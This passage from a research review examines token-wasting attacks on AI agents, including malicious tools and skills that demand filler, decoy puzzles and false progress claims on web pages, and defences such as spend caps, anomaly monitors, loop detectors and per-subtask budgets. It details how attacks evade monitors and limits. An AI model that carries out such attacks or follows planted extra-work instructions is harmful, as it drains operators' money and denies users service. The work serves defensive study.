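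The paper's best-known figure, a 658-fold increase, comes from the twelfth combination. Mistral Large normally needed 87 tokens for these simple requests and wrote 57,255 under attack, the fewest of any combination. Seed-32B wrote the most, 90,298, but its increase was only 95-fold because its baseline was 950 tokens. The lowest increase was 66-fold. At the illustrative price, 57,255 output tokens cost about 86 cents, which would roughly triple the cost of a 45-cent, 20-step agent run.

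In 76–96% of requests, the attack worked and the user still got a correct answer, compared with 84–100% correct answers with the original tools. Safety models that checked the full record of each run flagged fewer than 3% of the attacks, since the record contained nothing dangerous. The waste also affected other users, as an unrelated job on the same machines processed about half as many tokens per second as normal.

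The team also tried limits on the total tokens and tool calls per session. These bounded the cost, but for most models the attack's success rate stayed high even when the limits were tight, because the attack used as much of the allowance as it could. An attacker who guesses the limit can release the correct result just before the run reaches it, so the operator sees an expensive but successful task.

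An attacker would struggle to do the same with a web page, which gives much less control over the agent than a tool does. The user or developer has installed the tool, and the agent calls it because the task requires it. An attacker who controls the tool can set what the model must write in each call and withhold the result until the call passes a check. On a page, the attacker can only request extra work, and an agent that finds the request odd can open a different site. The experiment also ran in a simulator with tasks that needed only one tool, which ruled out some workarounds.

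### Attacks on more realistic agents

*Clawdrain* (Dong and Lu, 2026) tested a similar attack in complete installations of OpenClaw, where agents did find ways around it. The attacker publishes a malicious skill, a file of instructions with a script, which demands a similar series of calls with filler. Some models wrote a short program to generate the filler instead of writing it out. No run produced more than 5,333 output tokens in total, so an output cap of 8,000 tokens per call would never have triggered.

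The runs still used 2.7 to 16.4 times as many input tokens as ordinary requests, because the models reread the growing context at each call. The largest increase was on Gemini 2.5 Pro, from 13,337 to 218,697 tokens. DeepSeek V4 Flash used about 150,000 tokens at every setting, compared with 54,000 normally. A step budget wouldn't necessarily have helped either, because in one typical Gemini run the attack added only nine model calls and 56 seconds but multiplied the tokens by 8.9.

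In the worst case for the user, Claude Sonnet 4.6 used five times its normal input and didn't produce the expected result. Dong and Lu put the cost of this run at $1.01, compared with 19 cents for a normal request, but they left out the discount for cached text, which made up about 95% of the input. With that discount, at the illustrative prices, the run would cost about 21 cents and the normal request 5 cents.

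*OverServe* (Yu, Mamo and colleagues, 2026) gives the attacker even more control. The attacker is a customer who pays a flat fee for an online business service, writes the agent's request and supplies one of the agent's tools. The tool truthfully reports whether a background process, such as updating a staff directory, has finished. The request asks the agent to confirm that the process has finished before stopping. If other updates keep arriving, the process never finishes, and the agent keeps checking.

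On a task that involved creating a channel and posting a message, the attack increased the tool calls made by the agent running on Qwen3.8-27B from 5 to 200, the step budget. When the team tested the attack on such a task with a budget of 40, the same model made 40 calls. The amplification factor in such a test therefore largely reflects the budget the researchers chose. Sonnet 5 stopped after 26 calls, below the limit of 200.

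The largest increase, a factor of 94, came from a benchmark where agents write code that sends requests to simulated apps. Sonnet 5 normally sent 29 requests, but about 2,700 under attack. The original task still passed its checks in every attacked run because the extra work didn't interfere with it.

Yu and colleagues found that the attack required control of both the request and a tool, and a stranger who only controls a web page has neither. With the original request, the agent never used the attacker's tool. When no updates were arriving, the agent checked once and stopped.

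### Limits on money

A spend cap covers more attack routes than any other single limit, because long pages, long replies, decoys and extra steps all add to the same bill. It doesn't cover attacks that make the agent stop early or crash during a download.

However, a spend cap may not cover the whole bill. Anthropic's Managed Agents, a service that runs agents on Anthropic's own machines, counts only the cost of model tokens toward its cap. If a search service charges a separate fee for each query, the cap appears to exclude that fee. The service also counts tokens at list prices, so a customer with a discount reaches the cap before spending the full amount.

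The final bill can slightly exceed the cap because the software checks the total between requests and lets the current one finish. In Avilla's demonstration, the cap was 10 cents and the agent stopped at 12. The excess grows with the size of the request. A single call that reads 200,000 uncached tokens and writes 8,000 costs 72 cents. If 25 sub-agents each had such a call in progress and the software let them all finish, the run could exceed the cap by up to $18.

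Even so, a shared cap is much safer than separate ones. With a shared cap of $5, the 31 agents in the earlier example could cost at most about $23 in this worst case, instead of $1,116. Anthropic's Agent SDK counts sub-agents' spending toward the total. Once the total reaches the cap, recent versions refuse to start new sub-agents and stop those running in the background. Docker offers both a budget for the whole run and separate budgets that individual agents can join. If developers build their own cap using the "usage" field in Anthropic's SDK, it will miss everything the sub-agents spend, because that field covers only the main agent.

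A rate limit restricts how fast an account can spend but not how much it spends in total. A limit of 200,000 tokens per minute still allows 288 million a day, which would cost $86 to $864 as input, depending on caching. A rate limit can also help the attacker, since one stuck agent can use up the allowance it shares with the account's other agents.

A spending alert only notifies the owner that money is gone. It doesn't stop further spending, and nobody may read it until morning. The $7 Google Cloud budget and the $600 OpenAI limit in the earlier cases didn't stop the spending either, so an operator can't tell from a setting's name whether it works as a cap. The operator can find out by setting a very low limit on a test account and checking that requests fail.

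A prepaid balance works as a cap only if it can run out. Branden Jenkins's never did, because it refilled automatically from a bank card. Anthropic's service can notify a supervising program when a run reaches its cap, and the program then determines whether to raise it. A company whose program always raises the cap has the same problem as Jenkins, effectively no cap, and may not notice.

A cap on each run also doesn't limit total spending. If a thousand runs visit the same hostile page and each spends its full $5, the bill is $5,000. Avilla recommends combining per-run caps with limits for the whole organisation. But these limits create another way to deny service. If an organisation's limit is $500 a day, a hundred attacked runs use it up, and all its other agents stop until the next day.

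### Stop, ask or hand over partial work

When a run reaches a limit, the harness can end it. This is the most predictable choice for the operator, but the user may lose work that has already been paid for. In *MaxTurnsExceeded error during agent tool execution*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a developer reports that neither the final output nor the last tool result could be retrieved after the agent ran out of turns, and that trying one more round produced the same error. In *What does recursionLimit actually count in createAgent?*, nirgi describes a similar problem with LangChain's software. Developers can avoid this with some extra code. LangChain's *How to return state before hitting recursion limit* shows how an agent can track its remaining steps and return what it has before they run out.

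The harness can also pause and ask whether to continue. In Avilla's demonstration, an agent assigned to write a market report had run ten searches and written nothing when it reached its 10-cent cap. After the cap was raised to $5, it continued from the same point and finished at $1.83, so a legitimate task cost 18 times the original cap. The user had to decide without seeing a draft, which makes it hard to tell a thorough agent from one that a page has misled. Asking also doesn't help when a job runs overnight with nobody watching.

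Continuing is also risky because Anthropic's Agent SDK restores the full context when a developer resumes a session, so the model reads the hostile page again. If that page caused the waste, raising the limit allows more of it. A developer who suspects this is better off starting a new run without the page.

The third choice is to make the agent return what it has found so far. Browser Use reserves the last of its 100 steps for this, or starts doing it when 90% of the time has passed. In the earlier example of a 20-step task with a budget of 25, six needless steps left the user with nothing. With the last step reserved, the agent has 24 steps to work in and wastes six, so it completes 18 of the 19 steps it needs before writing the answer. The user gets a dishwasher table that may be missing one figure.

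Partial work has to be labelled clearly. When Browser Use's agent returns a result on reaching its limit, the run's status is "completed", and a separate field shows whether the agent considered the task unfinished. A program that checks only the status would mistake an incomplete table for a complete one. The hostile text also remains in the context when the model writes its answer, so the agent may repeat its claim that the comparison isn't valid until it covers the entire catalogue.

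For most web research, it seems best for the agent to hand over its partial work and ask whether to continue, because the user can judge from the result whether more is worth paying for. If the agent changes things, such as bookings or files, it may be safer to pause and let a person look, because half-finished changes can be worse than none.

### Long tasks need loose limits

Tight limits were easier to justify when agents could only do short tasks. Agents now complete work that would take a person a day or more. This work can require hundreds of steps and many sub-agents, so a limit high enough to allow it also allows a lot of waste.

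Suppose an operator's longest tasks cost up to $40 when no attack is involved, and the operator sets a single cap of $50 for all tasks. The dishwasher comparison normally costs 45 cents, so a hostile page could multiply its cost by about 110 without reaching the cap. A $1 cap on product comparisons would limit the factor to little more than 2. The operator can set a separate cap for each kind of task if the software can identify which kind it is running. That is easy for a shop whose agent only compares products, but hard for a general assistant that gets every request through the same text box.

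Even for one kind of task, honest costs vary widely. Identical runs in the earlier coding study differed about twofold in cost on average and up to 30-fold in tokens. If the operator sets the cap at twice the typical cost, it will stop some honest runs, and users will complain. If the operator sets it at 30 times, hardly any honest run will fail, but an attacker can spend nearly 30 times the normal amount. (Budgets that adjust to the task or to the agent's progress try to narrow this gap, and the next section covers them.)

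How tight a limit should be depends on how much is lost when a task fails. If a failed comparison only means the user has to ask again, a tight limit does little harm. If an agent has worked on a software project for six hours, stopping it just before the end could waste more money than the attack would have. It therefore makes sense to divide a long job's budget into stages and save the work after each one. A hostile page can then use up the current stage's budget, but it can't destroy earlier work or spend the money set aside for later stages.

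## Which defences go beyond fixed limits?

A fixed limit must allow the longest legitimate task to finish, so it still permits a lot of waste. Other defences try to detect the waste, or to stop page text from influencing when the agent finishes. Researchers have tested only some of these defences, mostly on small sets of tasks, and several make the agent worse at its normal work.

### Cleaning the page first

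Injection detectors look for text meant to take over a model or break its safety rules. Kumar and colleagues tested three of them (Llama Guard, Lakera and GA Guard) on their generic decoy problem. Unsurprisingly, none flagged it, since an arithmetic puzzle contains nothing harmful. A detector that looked for puzzles unrelated to the rest of the page might do better, but the team didn't test one.

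Two other defences change the text before the model reads it. In filtering, a second model (GPT-4o in these tests) removes whatever seems irrelevant to the user's question. In paraphrasing, a model rewrites the page in different words, which may break up the puzzle while keeping the facts. The table shows the results for both on questions about the MuSR stories.

| Defence | Decoy | Reasoning tokens | Accuracy |
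|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 540 | 60% |
| None | Generic | 3,710 | 100% |
| Filtering | Generic | 3,030 | 0% |
| Filtering | Tailored to the story | 450 | 30% |
| Paraphrasing | Generic | 250 | 50% |
| Paraphrasing | Tailored to the story | 820 | 40% |

Filtering failed badly against the generic decoy. The model still did most of the extra reasoning, and all its answers were about the puzzle instead of the story. The filter had probably kept the puzzle and deleted the story, perhaps because the generic decoy claims to be essential to answering the question. Against the tailored decoy, filtering removed the extra reasoning but also seems to have removed information the model needed. (The paper's text gives an accuracy of 40% here, not 30%. The text also describes the loss as roughly half, which fits the 30% in the table.)

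Paraphrasing worked better. It eliminated the extra reasoning caused by the generic decoy and left only about 280 extra tokens with the tailored one. The paper's conclusion that the defences are largely ineffective therefore seems to underrate paraphrasing.

However, these figures are weak evidence either way. All the accuracies are multiples of 10%, so the test may have used as few as ten questions, and it is hard to see why a puzzle would raise accuracy from 60% to 100%. The team didn't report how the tailored decoy performs on these stories without a defence, so we can't tell how much waste either method prevented. They also didn't report either method's effect on clean stories, which would show how much of the lost accuracy the defence caused.

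Paraphrasing is also expensive, because a model has to write out every page again. At the illustrative prices used earlier, rewriting an average page of 2,500 tokens costs about 4.5 cents and takes half a minute. Paraphrasing seven pages about dishwashers adds 32 cents to a 45-cent run, while a single decoy that triggers 7,000 reasoning tokens adds about 10 cents. A cheaper model could do the rewriting, but paraphrasing every page would still be worthwhile only if hostile pages were common or the rewriting had some other benefit.

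Li and colleagues, who developed the OTora attack, tested a different filter on their shopping agent. It scored everything the agent fetched for relevance, from 0 to 1, and discarded anything below a threshold. With no filter, the attack succeeded 87% of the time and the agent completed 95% of its normal tasks correctly. At a threshold of 0.7, the attack succeeded 48% of the time, but accuracy on normal tasks fell to 64%. At 0.9, the attack succeeded 22% of the time and accuracy fell to 41%.

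The filter also weakened the attacks that got through. At a threshold of 0.7, they multiplied reasoning by 6.3, compared with 9.7 without the filter. If these factors count only successful attacks, the expected factor per visit fell from 8.6 to 3.5. A better relevance score might achieve this with less loss of accuracy, but Li and colleagues write their puzzles to look relevant to the task, so they are hard to separate from useful text.

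### Setting effort from the request

A harness can also set the amount of reasoning for a task before the agent reads any web pages. Kumar and colleagues suggest estimating this from the user's question alone, because a page could otherwise manipulate the estimate to make the agent reason more. For example, a request to compare three dishwashers would get a low effort level, which a puzzle on a review site could not raise.

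They didn't test this, and a task's difficulty isn't always clear from the request. "Is this contract fair?" is a short question, but the answer may depend on forty pages of difficult text. Li and colleagues discuss a less strict version, also untested, in which an agent that has used up its reasoning allowance switches to brief planning or asks the user to confirm. They warn that an attacker could get around this by adding less reasoning to each step and making the run longer.

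Less reasoning may also make an agent easier to fool. In *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning*, Bi, Wang and colleagues (2026) planted pages promoting invented brands and asked search agents for product recommendations. When an agent running on Qwen3.8-27B came across an invented brand, it recommended that brand 34% of the time with explicit reasoning on and 50% with it off. For Kimi-K3, the rates were 38% and 48%. The study tested false product claims rather than wasted work, but an agent that believes a false review might also believe a false claim that its comparison is incomplete.

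### Watching for unusual use

A monitor can compare an agent's token use with what is normal for similar tasks. Li and colleagues measured how many reasoning tokens their shopping agent wrote per step in normal runs. They then stopped any run in which a single step exceeded the average by a set number of standard deviations (a measure of how much the count normally varies).

| Limit above the average | Attacks that succeeded | Reasoning factor | Normal tasks completed |
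|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 87% | 9.7 | 100% |
| 3 standard deviations | 80% | 9.6 | 93% |
| 2 standard deviations | 70% | 9.4 | 84% |
| 1.5 standard deviations | 58% | 9.2 | 72% |
| 1 standard deviation | 38% | 8.5 | 55% |

These false alarms are a serious problem when attacks are rare. With the loosest limit in the table, the monitor stops about 70 in every thousand honest tasks but reduces the attack's success rate by only seven percentage points. If one task in a thousand meets a hostile page, the monitor stops about a thousand honest tasks for each attack it prevents. The tightest limit has nearly the same ratio. A monitor this inaccurate shouldn't end runs by itself, but it could trigger a milder response, such as removing the latest page from the context and letting the agent continue.

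The monitor missed a surprising amount. If an attacked run had the normal number of steps but used 8.5 times the normal reasoning, at least one step must have used at least 8.5 times the average. For that step to stay within one standard deviation of the average, the standard deviation would have to be at least 7.5 times the average. So either normal steps varied enormously, or the attack spread its reasoning over many additional steps. The paper doesn't give the figures needed to tell which. If the attack added steps, a running total for the whole task would catch it even when a check on each step does not.

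A monitor could also check the content of the reasoning instead of its length. Kumar and colleagues propose using a small model or simple rules to look for signs of manipulation. They did not test this, and they cite research in which pressure from a prompt made a model's reasoning more cryptic. If the provider hides the reasoning, only the provider could run such a monitor.

### Catching loops

Repetition is easier to detect than excessive reasoning. In *Bounded Autonomy*, Chen and colleagues describe software that compares an agent's recent calls, their results and any changes they made. It looks for identical calls, recurring errors and stretches of work that change nothing. It uses fixed rules instead of another model, so it adds no tokens and doesn't follow instructions in page text.

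In the earlier example, an agent reloaded a shop's page 60 times and read 3.4 million extra tokens. A rule that stopped it after five identical requests would reduce this to about 250,000. The rule for recurring errors would probably also catch the coding agent whose test kept failing with the same message. But an attacker who runs the server can give each link a new address or reword each error. Software can ignore some of these differences, but if it ignores too many, it will mistake legitimate work for a loop. An agent may also have a good reason to repeat the same request, such as waiting for a file to finish processing.

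When an agent drifts without repeating a call, Chen and colleagues' software has to rely on changes in a company's records, such as a booking the agent has cancelled, to judge progress. A research agent changes no records, so by that standard it never makes progress. Its harness would need another measure, such as how many of the requested facts the agent has found in the last ten pages.

### Fixing the finish line in advance

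Xu and colleagues, who studied termination poisoning, suggest having a separate module check the agent's progress against objective criteria before the agent may continue. They also suggest that the harness keep trusted instructions apart from retrieved text and give less weight to a page's claims about progress. They present both ideas as preliminary and give no evidence that either would withstand an attacker who knew about it.

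For the dishwasher comparison, the harness could turn the user's request into an empty table of twelve cells, for four facts about each of three models, before the agent opens any page. When the agent has filled all twelve, ordinary code ends the loop. The review site's claim that a comparison must cover the whole catalogue doesn't affect this check because it adds no cells.

The page could still keep a cell empty, for example by never showing a price, so the harness would need a limit on attempts per cell. Code can't easily tell whether an entry is correct. A table fixed in advance may also leave out something important, such as a recall on one of the dishwashers. The agent could report such discoveries separately without treating them as new work.

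The harness could also use one model to read pages and another to plan. The reading model would have no tools and could return only the contents of the cells. A decoy problem might still waste its tokens, but an output cap would limit the loss on each page. The planning model would never receive the decoy problem or any of the page's instructions about how to work from then on, and it wouldn't have to reread the page at every later step. But this design doesn't prevent false answers. If a page leads the reading model to report that a price is unavailable, the planning model will probably accept the report.

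### A budget for each part of a task

Chen and colleagues combine several of these ideas in a complete system, which they tested on customer-service agents. A trusted controller divides each task into subtasks from a prepared plan. The agent can choose how to do a subtask but can't add new ones. Each subtask has its own token budget and a completion test that the agent can't see. The controller runs this test against the company's own records, so neither a claim by the agent nor a message from a tool can mark the work as complete. When a subtask is done, the controller replaces the conversation with a short list of facts, which also removes any padding an attacker has added.

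The operator has to trust the controller, the token counts, the records used to check the work, and the gateway that all model and tool calls pass through. The system offers no protection if an attacker controls any of these. It assumes that the attacker can change documents, tool results and error messages.

To set the budgets, the team first ran the agent on tasks without attacks. For each subtask, they calculated how much credit the agent would have needed to finish it. Before each model call, the gateway reserves enough tokens for the longest reply the model could write. Leaving out a small margin for counting errors, the credit a subtask needs is the largest value, over all its calls, of

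tokens already used + input of the next call + output cap.

Suppose a subtask takes two calls. The first reads 10,000 tokens and writes 500, and the second reads 12,000 and writes 500, so the agent uses 23,000 tokens. But with an output cap of 16,000, it needs a credit of 10,500 + 12,000 + 16,000 = 38,500 tokens before it can make the second call. The gateway returns the unused part afterwards.

The team took the most demanding subtask from each training task and found the level that covered 95% of them. They added a correction based on how far tasks left out of the calculation exceeded that level, and a 2% margin. All subtasks of the same kind of business get the same budget, unless a subtask's first request is already larger. A simple lookup therefore gets as much as the most demanding work, and an attacker could waste whatever the lookup does not need.

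The correction also can't set a budget if more than about one in twenty training tasks fail, because it treats a failed task as needing an infinite budget. In the test, the agents failed at least half of the banking tasks, and the paper doesn't explain how the team set the budgets for banking. Perhaps they used only training tasks that the agent had completed.

A subtask gets its budget once, and restarting or renaming it doesn't give it a new one. If the budget runs out or the software detects a loop, the controller stops the subtask and can try to recover it. To do so, it builds a new context from facts it has verified and leaves out the suspicious material, so the model doesn't read the hostile text again. The controller can make at most three recovery attempts per run, and they share 10% of the run's total token allowance.

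### What the budgets saved

Chen and colleagues tested the system on 127 tasks in airline, retail, telecom and banking service, plus a few in a mock setting. The comparison agent had the same plan but no budgets, completion tests or recovery. The table shows results for the strongest version of each attack on agents running on Qwen3.8-Flash. Without an attack, each agent used about 180,000 tokens per task.

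| Attack | Tokens, no defence | Tokens, with defence | Saving | Change in task success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four pieces of padding, 128 kilobytes each | 274,700 | 212,800 | 22.5% | From 57% to 43% |
| One tool result with 512 kilobytes of filler | 912,800 | about 211,000 | 76.9% | Down 3 points |
| Four false timeout errors | 218,300 | 207,200 | 5.1% | From 43% to 48% |

The large saving came from an attack that an ordinary limit on page size might also have stopped. At four bytes per token, the 512 kilobytes of filler is about 131,000 tokens, so the undefended agent probably read it five or six times. The defended agent used only about 31,000 more tokens than in a clean run, which is less than one full reading, so the gateway probably blocked most of the filler before it reached the model. A page-size limit would do the same, but the team didn't test one separately.

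The defence saved less against padding, and the agent completed fewer tasks. This attack was also stronger than one a web page could deliver, because the padding reached the model as a user message. The saving against false errors was small partly because four errors waste little. The earlier attack with a failing test kept agents going for up to 100 rounds, and the experiment doesn't show how the system would handle an attack that long.

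The results on DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash were similar. The defence cut token use from about 720,000 to 186,000 with the largest filler, from 221,000 to 189,000 with the most padding, and from 180,000 to 165,000 with four false errors. In all three cases, the defended agent completed fewer tasks than the undefended one.

The defended agent on Qwen completed 55–64% of its tasks with recovery and only 21–31% without it, averaged over all strengths of each attack. A budget that only stopped the agent would therefore have saved tokens but still let the attacker deny most users a result. Even with recovery, the agent completed fewer tasks than the 76% it completed without an attack.

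Chen and colleagues don't report how often the system stopped an honest task by mistake. The closest evidence is the success rate without an attack, which stayed at 76% on Qwen and rose from 83% to 86% on DeepSeek. On Qwen, the defended agent completed two fewer retail tasks and one fewer telecom task, but two more airline tasks and one more banking task. Chance could explain all of these small differences. A false stop followed by a successful recovery wouldn't show up in these figures.

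The system barely changed overall token use on clean tasks, which rose by 0.2% on Qwen and fell by 1.4% on DeepSeek. Telecom tasks, however, used 9.1% more tokens on Qwen and 4.6% more on DeepSeek. These figures exclude the runs needed to set the budgets, which the operator has to repeat for every model and kind of business. The experiment had 354 training tasks. If each used as many tokens as the test tasks in the same business, running them all once on Qwen would take about 80 million tokens, or between $24 and $240 at the illustrative input prices. A large customer-service operation could easily afford that.

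This system would be harder to apply to a general web agent. An airline knows in advance what a cancellation involves and can check its own records to see whether it happened. Most web research has no prepared plan, and there is no trusted record of which dishwasher is best. The one-time budgets, fixed rules for loops and clean restart would still be useful, but the harness would need a weaker completion test, such as the table of twelve cells.

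### The price of caution

Warning an agent to be careful is the easiest defence to add, but it also uses tokens. Bi and colleagues gave ten models a prompt that warned them about manipulated pages, and token use rose for all ten, by 24.5% on average. Claude Opus 4.8 had the largest increase, from 23,300 to 35,400 tokens per query, and its searches and page visits rose from about 6 to more than 8. GLM-5.2 had the smallest increase, at under 9%.

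The extra work reduced how often Claude recommended the invented brand, from 52% to 33% of cases where the false evidence was most convincing. With the warning, GLM-4.7-Flash used about 18% more tokens but still recommended the brand in 47% of such cases, down from 65%.

If its only purpose is to prevent waste, such a prompt could easily cost more than it saves. In the earlier example where one task in a thousand met a hostile page, the attack raised an operator's total bill by less than 0.3%. A warning that added 24.5% to every task would cost about eighty times as much. The comparison is rough, because Bi and colleagues measured the increase only on searches with poisoned pages available, and agents may check less when nothing looks suspicious. A prompt that encourages checking could also help an attacker, since termination poisoning works partly through requests for one more verification.

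Page content can also slow down safety checks that a language model performs, so these checks need their own token and time limits.

### Attackers who adapt

A defence that works against a fixed text may fail once the attacker knows about it. In these tests, the tailored decoys of Kumar and colleagues, meant to be hard to filter out, came closest to an adaptive attack. But the team didn't keep revising them to beat a particular filter.

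Li and colleagues optimised their attack to preserve the agent's answers, not to get past their filter or monitor. Chen and colleagues used the same payloads with and without their defence. An attacker who knew about the budgets could try to make every subtask use nearly all of its budget without triggering the loop detector. The system's overall cap would still hold, but the defence would probably save less.

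Attacks can become much more effective when the attacker adapts, as happened when the program built by Xu and colleagues revised its planted texts after each failure. An attacker can also buy the same detector as the victim and test attacks against it in private, so the protection measured in these tests may not last once a defence is widely used.

### Training models to resist

Training models to distrust instructions in retrieved text should help against obvious commands, such as one to print a single word five million times. It may help less against a page that presents extra work as part of the user's task, because there is no obvious command for the model to reject.

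The evidence on whether such training reduces waste is indirect. Kumar and colleagues found higher token use under attack in some newer models, and Xu and colleagues found large differences between models, but neither team tested the same model with and without the training.

To reduce waste, training would have to teach a model to skip work the user doesn't need, even when the work is harmless and the page gives a plausible reason for it. Teaching the model to recognise suspicious text isn't enough, since a model can call a prompt strange and still solve the puzzle in it. Training would also have to avoid making the model so suspicious that extra checks use up the computation it saves by skipping work.
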